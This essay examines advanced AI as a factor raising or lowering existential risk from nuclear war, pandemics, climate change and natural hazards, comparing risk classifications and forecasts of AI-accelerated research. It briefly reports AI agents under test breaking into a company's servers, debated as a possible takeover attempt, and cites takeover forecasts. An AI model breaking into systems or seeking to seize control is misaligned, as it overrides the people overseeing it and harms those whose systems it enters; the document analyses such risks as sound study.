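# Advanced AI as a risk factor or security factor for nuclear, biological, climate and natural catastrophes

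## What are existential risk factors and security factors?

An existential risk factor is a condition that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, whether or not it could cause one by itself. An existential security factor is a condition that lowers that probability. The terms come from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). They are used to discuss conditions such as war, bad government and economic decline, which are seldom listed as ways the world might end but may matter a good deal to whether it does. Advanced AI, meaning AI systems that do a large share of skilled cognitive work, including research, could be a risk factor, a security factor or both. A nuclear exchange, a pathogen, a changed climate or a volcanic eruption would cause the deaths directly, and AI could make the event more or less likely, or more or less deadly.

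### Catastrophes and hazards

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the most obvious form. He described two others in a 2020 interview with Andy Fitch: a collapse that ruins the environment so badly that survivors remain foragers forever, and a totalitarian regime that takes global power and that nobody can ever escape. All three are permanent, so a disaster that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors rebuilt within a few centuries.

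The wider term, global catastrophe, covers disasters that gravely damage human well-being worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. The threshold varies between writers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets it at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and treats existential risk as a subset. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project that uses AI systems as forecasters. Its gravest category is the loss of a tenth of the world's population. The systems forecast an 8.5 per cent chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2050, and a chance of under 5 per cent that AI will kill about a billion people. These figures aren't comparable to estimates of existential risk, because humanity could well recover from a disaster of that size.

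A hazard is the direct source of harm, such as nuclear warheads, a pathogen, climate warming or a volcanic eruption. Most writers divide existential risk by hazard, as Ord did when he estimated it numerically.

### Ord's estimates

The figures below are Ord's best guesses in 2020 for the chance of an existential catastrophe within the following hundred years.

| Hazard | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 |
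| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural hazards (eruptions, impacts, stellar explosions) | about 1 in 10,000 |
| AI that does not share human values | about 1 in 10 |
| All causes, including some not listed here | about 1 in 6 |

In the podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explains the reasoning behind his risk estimates. His estimate of natural risk has the firmest support. *Homo sapiens* has lasted roughly 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards carried a 1 per cent risk per century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. The true risk must therefore be far smaller, and Ord infers from this record that it is below 1 in 2,000 per century. No such record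 exists for hazards that people created only recently. Ord rates engineered pandemics as much riskier than natural ones because a natural pathogen evolves to spread, and kills its host only so far as that helps, whereas a weapon's designer may be trying to kill as many people as possible.

Ord knows of no mechanism by which warming would end civilisation for good, so his 1 in 1,000 estimate for climate change mostly reflects the chance that science has missed one. As a precedent, he notes that nuclear weapons had existed for almost four decades before anyone thought of nuclear winter.

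Ord warns readers against treating the numbers as objective or precise. He means them to show the right order of magnitude, and says each could easily be three times too high or too low. He also assumes that people will take these dangers seriously and act, and thinks the total would be about twice as high if they did not.

### How the picture moved by 2024

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord reassessed four of the hazards. He judged that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the changes in pandemic and AI risk were mixed, with no clear direction. He gave no new estimates because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed that much. He does not appear to have published new estimates since.

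Two changes have made the worst climate outcomes look less likely. Emissions are no longer near RCP 8.5, the most extreme of the four standard scenarios, and are heading for somewhere between the lowest two. The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, has also narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Ord notes that lower emissions made the world safer, while the narrower range is evidence that it was already safer than people feared. A commenter on the forum copy of *The Precipice Revisited* pointed out that the IPCC now also expects serious impacts at lower temperatures than before. Someone, apparently Ord, conceded in reply that "mixed" might be the better word for climate too.

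Ord gave three reasons for his judgement about nuclear risk. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war than he had thought likely when he wrote the book. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, was due to expire in February 2026. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 per cent of the money for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had stopped funding it. Ord also expected nuclear stockpiles to grow, which matters particularly for his estimate of existential risk. He had kept that estimate low partly because nobody knew of a way that a war with existing stockpiles could lead to human extinction.

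Health institutions performed worse during Covid than Ord had expected, and governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, but several vaccines were ready within a year, when experts had predicted at least two. DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold increased the number of protein structures available to biologists from about 50,000 to 200 million. Ord saw no direct effect on existential risk from this, but he thought that faster biology might create new dangers and leave less time to prepare for them. He also expected language models to increase the number of people able to make a dangerous pathogen. Very few people want to do so, but a larger group is more likely to include someone who does. If one person in a million had the motive (an illustrative figure), a group of a thousand capable people would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of including at least one such person, and a group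 of a million would have about a 63 per cent chance.

Some readers dispute even the orders of magnitude. Vasco, a commenter on the talk, put the annual risk of extinction through nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion, which he calculated to be about 840,000 times lower than Ord's figure. Another commenter objected that such a small number requires near-certainty about the model behind it, because giving a weight of just one in a thousand to a model that puts the yearly risk at one in a million keeps the average at or above one in a billion, more than a hundred times Vasco's estimate. Vasco answered that a model deserves less weight when its predictions clash with the record of past wars. The objection seems sound, but it only counts against extreme confidence and doesn't confirm Ord's 1 in 1,000.

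There is a more basic objection to the AI figure. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* calls such estimates guesses that no validated method supports, and warns policymakers not to treat them like other forecasts. Ord himself had told Fitch that such probabilities rest on the best available evidence and some inductive reasoning, because nobody can run repeated trials.

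### Risk factors and security factors

Ord's point about language models and pathogens is hard to place in a table of hazards, because the pathogen is the hazard and AI changes how many people can make it. Michael Aird, a researcher who wrote a series of responses to the book, similarly could not tell whether Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI included systems that do harm as a by-product, for instance by destabilising nuclear strategy.

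*The Precipice* offers a second way of dividing total existential risk, which Ord borrowed from the Global Burden of Disease studies. Researchers on those studies sort the world's ill health by cause, such as cancer or heart attacks, and also estimate how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked. Smoking causes ill health through cancer, heart disease and other conditions, so its share is made up of parts of theirs.

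Similarly, we can measure an existential risk factor by how far total existential risk would fall without it. Ord's standard example is war between great powers. Great-power rivalry drove the development of the atomic bomb and then the Cold War arms build-up, and hostile states build more weapons and cooperate less on everything else. Ord guessed in 2020 that ruling out great-power war for a century would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. Since he put the total at 1 in 6, that is 1 in 60, or roughly 1.7 percentage points, which is more than a hundred times his figure for all natural hazards combined.

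Let R(f) be total existential risk when a condition is at level f. The condition is a risk factor if R rises with f, and a security factor if R falls. Great-power war's contribution to the risk is R at the present level minus R with no such war, or 1/6 − 3/20 = 1/60. Ord suggests education, peace and prosperity as possible security factors. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) applies the idea to AI and states explicitly that a risk factor can also work by reducing humanity's ability to respond to a catastrophe. Because factors overlap, their shares need not add up to 100 per cent, which makes it hard to divide the credit for a change in risk.

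How much a factor matters depends heavily on which hazards it affects. Ord worked through some numbers for climate change in a conversation with Wiblin and colleagues. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance of extreme warming, and that extreme warming would make natural pandemics ten times as dangerous. The added risk is 1/20 × 9 × 1/10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Now suppose that ordinary warming strains governments enough to raise the risk from engineered pandemics by a tenth. That adds 1 in 300. Ord roughly guessed that climate change adds between 0.1 and 1 per cent as a risk factor, which is at least as much as its direct risk. He said that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk consider climate change much more dangerous than he does, largely because of indirect effects like these. By the same arithmetic, a modest influence of AI on engineered pandemics would outweigh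 a very large one on asteroid impacts.

Ord also called the idea dangerous, because nearly every good cause can pass as a security factor and people may convince themselves that the work they already liked is the work that protects humanity. The same worry applies to AI, which affects almost everything. Calling AI a risk factor for a hazard means little without a mechanism and some idea of how large the effect is.

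### Factors that change direction

Ord allows for variables with a non-monotonic effect on existential risk, raising it over part of their range and lowering it over another. He proposes treating them as "a more complex kind of factor".

Aird suggested that economic growth from an unusually low level might protect people, while further growth from a high level might add risk. A poor world cannot pay for hospitals or disease surveillance, and a rich one may acquire dangerous technologies before it has learned to govern them. Aird did not estimate the level at which growth would start to add risk. Ord lists global stagnation among the stressors that raise existential risk. Aird thought this was probably right, but he could imagine kinds of stagnation that would lower the risk.

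AI may well be a similarly complicated factor. Ord attributes the highest risks humanity now faces to technology, but also holds that humanity cannot outlast natural hazards without more of it. AI's "level" is harder to define because capability, speed of improvement and breadth of access can vary separately. A system that gives expert help in virology may lower R if only vaccine laboratories and health agencies have it, but may raise R if anyone can use it, because more people could then mount an attack. Greater capability might lower R again if detection and vaccine design became fast enough to contain whatever an attacker releases. Nobody has measured this curve. Evidence from present models bears on its slope at the world's current position, which is a weak guide to its slope further along.

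### Hazard, tool and background condition

AI can also play different parts in a catastrophe, and Ord's 1 in 10 concerns AI as the hazard itself. He put a 50 per cent chance on people creating something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 per cent chance on humanity then losing control of its future. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, takes a grimmer view in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He thinks a swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and he puts the chance of a takeover at about 50 per cent if developers build as fast and as easily as they can.

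AI is a tool when a human attacker supplies the intention. Broad and Metz's *New York Times* article *AI could possibly end humanity* reports the fear that AI could help unskilled but malicious people make viruses or toxic substances. It also reports that Anthropic, an AI developer, said it had foiled several efforts by scientists whose research could have led to biological weapons. If AI helped someone make a pathogen, the pathogen would still be the hazard.

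AI can raise existential risk as a background condition, without any attack by or through an AI system. In the interview with Fitch, Ord gives the example of mass unemployment. If AI replaced most human labour, including intellectual work, states might struggle to support citizens who no longer earned wages, and opportunistic politicians might offer radical remedies. Governments under that strain would have less capacity to deal with any particular existential risk.

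Observers can disagree about whether an incident was an attempted AI takeover, which counts towards the risk from AI itself, or the misuse of a tool, which counts towards the hazard that its user causes. In 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Christiano thinks the episode unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. It describes AI as a powerful tool that governments and criminals can use to do harm, though it grants that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

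## How are AI's indirect effects on catastrophes classified?

An indirect effect is a change that AI makes to the probability or severity of a catastrophe whose hazard is something other than AI. Researchers have no standard way of classifying these effects. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* lists earlier taxonomies of AI risk, which sort by who is accountable for the harm, what kind of security an attacker threatens, or whether the danger arises before or after deployment. None of these taxonomies would show whether AI had contributed to a pandemic or a nuclear war. The schemes below come closer and differ mainly in what they sort by.

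### Accident, misuse and structure

In 2019 the AI governance researchers Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third category, structural risk, to the familiar categories of accident and misuse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* defines all three. Accident risk comes from a fault or oversight that makes a system behave in an unexpected and harmful way. Misuse risk comes from people who deliberately use AI to do harm. Structural risk comes from the way a system "shapes the broader environment in ways that could be disruptive or harmful". For example, even if one country's software for tracking missile submarines works as intended and nobody uses it to attack, a rival may fear losing its ability to retaliate and prepare to launch sooner in a crisis.

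Many indirect effects are structural in this sense, but the category is so wide that calling an effect structural explains little about it. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) describes the category more narrowly, as harm that emerges from many people's actions and from diffuse changes rather than from any single acute event. Rising unemployment fits that description better than a war does. The boundary of misuse is also unclear. Bales classifies AI-assisted biological weapons as misuse, but he notes that a pathogen might escape by accident from the laboratory that made it. In that case the AI would have worked properly and nobody would have intended the release.

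The scheme classifies harms by how they arise. It doesn't distinguish between hazards or between large and small effects, and it has no category for benefits, such as an AI system halving the time needed to develop a vaccine.

### A graph from current AI to each hazard

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, the computer scientists Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw a graph linking AI, as it was in 2022 or soon would be, to six sources of existential risk: nuclear weapons, biological threats, environmental damage, natural hazards, lasting repressive regimes and unaligned artificial general intelligence (a system with broadly human abilities whose goals conflict with ours). The links run through politics and the information ecosystem, which includes social media, web search and other channels through which people learn about the world. The graph also has a box for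 general risk factors, which can worsen any of the six.

Most of the important edges start from relations between states. An AI arms race could divert money and attention from other dangers and tempt developers to skimp on safety, which raises the risk from unaligned AI. Growing tension could also lead to a great-power war, which would raise nuclear and biological risk. Cybersecurity affects the six sources only through these relations, for example if AI makes cyberattacks easier than defence and rivals become more suspicious of each other as a result.

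Two edges lead from AI to social media, one for deliberate disinformation and one for unintended effects, such as recommendation systems that show people only what they already believe. Further edges lead from social media to three effects. Polarised politicians refuse to compromise, so legislation on every kind of risk stalls. People who distrust health authorities ignore quarantines or refuse vaccines, so a pandemic spreads further. A public that can't agree on the facts about climate change does less about it.

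In the remaining edges, AI affects biological risk directly by helping malicious people design pathogens, and environmental risk directly through emissions from training. Surveillance changes the relation between states and citizens and makes a lasting repressive regime more likely. Corporate lobbying and disputes over regulation weaken political decision-making. Natural hazards have no edge of their own, because Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen expect AI to worsen them only through the general factors.

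Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen conclude, with high uncertainty, that international relations deserve the most attention, because tensions between states affect five of the six sources. They describe direct links to only three (nuclear, biological and unaligned AI), so the count presumably includes indirect effects through diverted resources. They don't quantify the links, so a factor with fewer but stronger links could matter more.

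They also leave out AI's benefits and don't try to assess its net effect, although they accept that AI could do a great deal to help people plan and carry out responses to existential risks. Every edge in the graph therefore raises risk, and the graph could not show AI as a security factor even if it were one. Showing that for biological risk would require a second edge from AI, for better vaccines and earlier detection, and some estimate of which edge was stronger.

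### Slow erosion and interacting harms

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, classifies AI existential risks by how the catastrophe unfolds. In the decisive type, an artificial superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe through one abrupt, large-scale event. In the accumulative type, smaller disruptions such as disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses weaken societies over time, until some triggering event causes a collapse from which they can't recover. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with Ord's view that an existential catastrophe is by nature a single decisive event. The disagreement may be partly about wording, since even a slow decline has some point after which recovery is impossible.

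The accumulative type can include indirect effects because the trigger could come from outside AI. For example, a natural pandemic that a healthy society would have contained might cause the collapse of a society that AI had already weakened. But the distinction does not address whether AI made the trigger itself more likely, and it has no separate category for small improvements that accumulate and make a society stronger.

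Bales describes a similar process as a polycrisis, a set of harms that make one another worse. In his model, AI causes several distinct harms, which interact to do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and the result causes or amounts to an existential catastrophe.

His main reason is that some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with the others. Inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state, adding to the strain from unemployment that Ord described. Repeated emergencies can use up the people and money needed for the next one, much as Covid's peaks left British health services with little spare capacity. Wealthy people can shield themselves from the damage and so have less reason to act, while disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what is wrong.

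This mechanism would apply equally well to a pandemic or a nuclear crisis, but Bales mentions those only in a footnote, as other catastrophes to which a weakened society might be more vulnerable. He concentrates on lasting concentrations of power, gradual loss of human control and AI takeover. He grants that interactions can also reduce harm, as when a dramatic accident leads governments to regulate AI carefully, but he deliberately sets benefits aside and compares his approach to NASA's practice of studying how a mission could fail. That is reasonable for showing that the scenario deserves attention, but it leaves the net effect open.

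### Defences, vulnerability and exposure

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) sorts defences into prevention, which stops a catastrophe from starting; response, which stops it from growing to a global scale; and resilience, which stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone.

Let p be the chance that prevention fails, q the chance that response then fails, and r the chance that resilience fails after that. The chance of extinction is p × q × r. With made-up values of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01, it is 1 in 5,000. If AI doubles p by enabling more people to make pathogens and halves q by speeding up vaccine development, these two large effects cancel out and the chance of extinction is still 1 in 5,000.

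The arithmetic can account for AI helping at one stage and doing harm at another, so this scheme suits indirect effects better than schemes that cover only harms. It doesn't explain how AI changes p, q or r. It also fits extinction better than permanent dystopia, since stockpiles and shelters that help people survive a disaster offer little protection against a regime that nobody can remove.

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) use the terms hazard, vulnerability and exposure in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*. For a large eruption, the ash and gas are the hazard, dependence on a few grain-growing regions is a vulnerability, and exposure is the extent to which people and their food supply lie in the eruption's path. These terms cover undramatic weaknesses that a list of hazards would leave out. According to Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, Liu and colleagues also gave examples of how narrow AI, built for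 limited tasks, could be enough to pose an existential risk. The terms can be hard to apply because one development can fit more than one of them. An arms race, for example, is a vulnerability if it weakens cooperation against some other danger, but it also increases the hazard if it adds weapons.

### AI as a threat and as an influence on other threats

The *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* by RAND, a US research organisation, covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Congress asked for these six risks, according to a commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank. RAND carried out the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security after Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022.

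In their assessment, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) give AI its own chapter, but the leading consequence they list is that AI amplifies the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They also name four factors that influence all six threats: technological change, the maturity of global governance, failures of human development, and interactions among the hazards. AI is therefore both one of the threats and part of technological change, which influences all of them. They say AI could multiply some risks and reduce others, for instance through new vaccines or better asteroid monitoring.

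They acknowledge that this rests on little data and little rigorous modelling of AI risk, and they judged the evidence inadequate to suggest that AI's added effects would lead to global catastrophe within the period they studied. Their table for the next decade lists AI risk as increasing, which is not quite consistent with their statement in the text that the uncertainties are too large to determine changes in risk with any confidence.

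Some of the effects they describe also look small. They cite a 2019 estimate that training one AI model released about 600,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, roughly 55 times the 11,000 pounds an average person emits in a year. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite the same estimate for the edge from AI to environmental risk in their graph. Training today's models may take far more energy, but the edge would look the same however large the effect was.

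CNAS (2024), another Washington think tank, also describes many AI catastrophes as variants of problems that the US government already treats as priorities, such as nuclear escalation and biological attack. PreventionWeb's *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?* summarises a study that ranks AI as probably the gravest of four hazards, above pandemics, supervolcanoes and solar flares. According to the study, AI might also help to reduce the risk of events such as nuclear war. Such a list, like Ord's, has no obvious place for an AI-assisted pandemic and may count it under both AI and pandemics.

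### Two hard cases

In the first case, a small group uses an AI model to work out how to produce a dangerous virus, then releases the virus. In the second, two nuclear-armed states are racing to build the most capable AI. One of them expects to fall permanently behind, bombs the other's data centres, and starts a war that turns nuclear. No AI system malfunctions in either case, and neither side in the war needs AI to carry out its attack.

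| Scheme | Pathogen made with AI help | War begun over an AI race |
|---|---|---|
| Accident, misuse, structure | Misuse | Structural |
| Causal graph | Direct edge from AI to biological risk | Edge through relations between states to nuclear risk |
| Decisive or accumulative | Possible trigger, if AI had already weakened society | Possible trigger, if AI had already weakened society |
| Polycrisis | One of the interacting harms | A danger to which a weakened society is more vulnerable |
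| Prevention, response, resilience | Failure of prevention; AI may help the response | Failure of prevention |
| Hazard, vulnerability, exposure | AI increases the hazard | The race is a vulnerability, or part of the hazard |
| RAND's six threats | AI and pandemics | Nuclear war, and perhaps AI |

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's categories separate the two cases, while the defence layers group them together. The separation is useful to an AI company, which can refuse to help with dangerous virology but can't use product safeguards to stop a war over who builds the next AI system. A civil defence agency may find the defence layers more useful because it cares less about who was at fault than about whether the disaster can still be contained.

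Kasirzadeh's types fit both cases poorly. The events are abrupt, like her decisive catastrophes, but no superintelligence causes them. They could also strike a society that AI had not weakened, in which case no harm has accumulated. She lists malicious use among the social risks that can build up, so her scheme could include the pathogen as one disruption among many, but not as a catastrophe by itself.

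How a catastrophe is classified also affects what governments prepare for. For response and recovery, the table of measures compiled by Willis and colleagues includes faster development of medical countermeasures for pandemics, and stockpiles of food and medicine for nuclear war. The entry for AI is "not applicable", because they consider the possible pathways and outcomes too uncertain. Officials who classified a virus engineered with AI's help only under AI would find no response measures in the table, although the virus would require much the same vaccines and hospital beds as any other.

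Part of the disagreement is about the word "risk". Kasirzadeh points out that people use it for an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, or its probability multiplied by its cost. If "risk" means the cause, a pandemic or nuclear war that AI helped bring about can reasonably be called an AI risk, but someone who means the event will call it a pandemic or a nuclear war. Sorting by hazard seems better for planning a response, while sorting by how AI contributes is better for deciding what to change about AI.

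### Routes and hazards

One table can combine the two ways of sorting. Its rows are five routes: the speed of technological change, the balance between attack and defence, state capacity (a government's ability to learn what is happening, decide and act), cooperation between states, and resilience (the ability to absorb a shock, keep essential services running and recover). The routes overlap, since a government that can't make decisions will also struggle to keep hospitals supplied. The entries draw on mechanisms from Willis and colleagues and from Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, along with some plausible extensions. They show possible effects but don't estimate their size.

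| Route | Nuclear war | Pandemics | Climate change | Eruptions and impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | New military technology outpaces arms control | New biological tools outpace regulation; vaccines arrive sooner | Low-carbon technology improves faster; so does resource extraction | Detection and deflection methods improve sooner |
| Attack and defence | Retaliatory forces become easier to find and destroy | More people can make pathogens; detection and treatment improve | Little direct effect | Little direct effect |
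| State capacity | False warnings mislead leaders; better analysis corrects errors | Earlier warning; public distrust weakens health measures | Better information; polarisation blocks legislation | Better monitoring and evacuation planning |
| Cooperation | Arms races erode trust | Rivalry encourages bioweapons and hinders joint surveillance | Rivalry distracts governments from climate policy | Rivalry hinders joint planetary defence |
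| Resilience | Failures of AI-run infrastructure slow recovery; better planning speeds it | Attacks on power grids disrupt hospitals; new medicines save lives | Better adaptation; greater strain if essential systems fail | Better planning for food and relief; greater strain if essential systems fail |

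## Can governance keep up if AI speeds up research?

If AI systems come to do a large share of research, dangerous technologies could arrive sooner, and so could protective ones such as vaccines. Parliaments, regulators and treaty conferences would still work at the pace of people, who have to read, meet, argue and vote.

Governance lag is the time between the appearance of a dangerous capability and working rules or institutions that contain it. The same lag does more harm when research speeds up, because the average number of uncontained dangerous technologies equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the lag. As a rough example, suppose one arrives every ten years and institutions take 20 years to contain it. About two would then be uncontained at any time. If AI made them arrive ten times as fast and the lag stayed the same, there would be about twenty, and governments would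 have to contain each one in two years to get back to two.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Writers on technology law call this mismatch the pacing problem. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe it as digital technologies developing faster than the regulation and social norms that govern them. They expect AI-led research to make it ten times worse.

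Governance lags partly because of a dilemma David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a society can change it cheaply but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Regulators usually deal with this by learning as they go, from accidents, court cases and studies of users. This learning takes years, and faster research would leave less time for it.

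### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably drive as much technological progress in less than ten years as would take a hundred years at the average pace of the last century.

According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. AI's contribution depends on how many systems developers can run and how capable each one is. The computing power available for running models (inference compute) grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model at a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year. Together these trends would allow the number of AI "researchers" to grow 25-fold each year. This growth makes little difference while AI can do only a small part of research, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match the combined research effort of all humans within two decades, and possibly within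 one.

They then estimate how fast AI research effort would grow in the ten years after it reached that point.

| Yearly growth after parity | Conservative scenario | Aggressive scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | None | 2 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| Computing power for running models | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| AI research effort | 5 times | 25 times |
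| AI research effort over the decade | About 10 million times | About 100 trillion times |

Progress grows more slowly than research effort because each discovery tends to be harder than the last and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. They round this up to 1,000, then multiply by ten because research also needs laboratories, equipment and trials. The increase in the conservative scenario is 1,000 times the resulting 10,000-fold requirement.

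Growth of 10,000 times in a decade is only about 2.5 times a year, so the argument can hold even if AI progress slows severely. It is weaker on laboratories and trials, because the tenfold allowance is a guess. If cognitive work can't replace physical experiments, the experiments limit how much AI can speed up research. For example, if a fifth of a project's time goes on trials that can't be shortened, removing every other delay makes the project at most five times faster.

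MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI researchers could extract more from existing data, replace some experiments with simulations and design the rest much better. They add that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply a century's worth even if medicine stood still. That supports their headline claim but matters less for governance, because new theorems give regulators little to do. Governance depends more on the speed of the fields that produce weapons and defences, and these may not speed up equally. AI can design a protein on a computer, but a vaccine still has to go through trials in people.

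### Asymmetric acceleration

MacAskill and Moorhouse call it asymmetric acceleration when technology speeds up but other things do not. If every process ran ten times faster, including thought and conversation, history would take the same course in less time. But people can't think ten times faster, so speeding up technology is like slowing down everyone who has to deal with it. They compare this to living through the last century's changes while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

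The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days. At ten times the speed, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the administration had had only 24 hours to decide, it would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

Institutions also have fixed timetables. The US medicines regulator, the FDA, has to announce advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance. Its meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the notice rule may be part of the reason. Faster research would not have shortened that wait, because the trial was already finished.

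### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers technologies that institutions might never catch up with. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't uninvent a technology, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black ball mainly by luck.

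His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes that almost everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve problems that require all states to cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would use a destructive weapon even if it badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

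His best-known example is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make. If physics had allowed anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with household materials, tighter export controls could not have saved cities, because some of the millions of people able to build a bomb would have used one. He also describes weapons that reward whichever state strikes first, and a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions would be catastrophic.

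Passing a law sooner would do little against a black ball like easy nukes, because ordinary enforcement would fail. Bostrom discusses much stronger policing and global governance as remedies. Policing that could stop every attack might require close surveillance of nearly everyone. A tyrant could use that surveillance to make a regime permanent, which would also be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition.

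Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. That seems right, but the evidence for the hypothesis is thin. Our survival so far is little evidence about technologies nobody has invented, and a defence might appear alongside the weapon. AI would matter here mainly by speeding up invention, which would leave less time to prepare for a technology that devastates civilization by default, if one is possible.

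### Is AI speeding up research in 2026?

MacAskill and Moorhouse published their forecast in March 2025. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gathers later evidence, mostly about AI research itself.

Many of the strongest claims come from the AI laboratories. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude, its AI model, made them about four times as productive. Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It said its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for its 2025 models. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

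These figures measure use and opinion more than discoveries. A company can merge more code without learning more, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Becker and colleagues found in 2025 that AI tools slowed down experienced open-source programmers. Reported gains are clearly rising, but nobody has measured how much faster the research itself now goes.

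Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI progress could become self-sustaining, which would mean that better AI speeds up research enough to keep progress accelerating without more staff or computing power. In their model this happens if

r × e × c > 1

where r is the return to research (how fast algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort), e is how much research effort rises with each unit of AI capability, and c is how much capability rises as algorithms become more efficient. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They put r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, and c at about 6.5. So e has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

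The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. If researchers became four times as productive over that period, the gain was about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. If their productivity doubled, which is the top of METR's range, the gain was about 4 per cent per point.

The result is sensitive to r. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms now become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. Using that estimate in their formula and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent figure would exceed. But research inputs have probably also grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which raises the threshold again. They describe the calculation as very rough and say that the return has been rising, so self-sustaining acceleration could still come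 soon.

A failure to reach the threshold would not refute MacAskill and Moorhouse, because their conservative scenario has no feedback loop. Another finding that Cunningham and colleagues discuss is a bigger problem for that scenario. Better algorithms seem to help most when developers also have more computing power for training, but the scenario assumes that this computing power stops growing while algorithms keep improving. In the extreme case, where better algorithms are useless without more computing power for training, only the number of running models would grow. It would double every year and reach about 1,000 times its starting level in a decade, a tenth of what MacAskill and Moorhouse require.

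Cunningham and colleagues also expect acceleration to come first in narrow tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. Data, electricity and money could all run short. Local opposition in America ended at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

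A century of progress in a decade therefore remains a forecast, and the evidence that AI is speeding up research outside software is still weak. But a much smaller speed-up would strain institutions too. By the earlier arithmetic, doubling the speed of research would double the number of uncontained dangers unless governments also acted twice as fast.

### How long did rules for DNA synthesis take?

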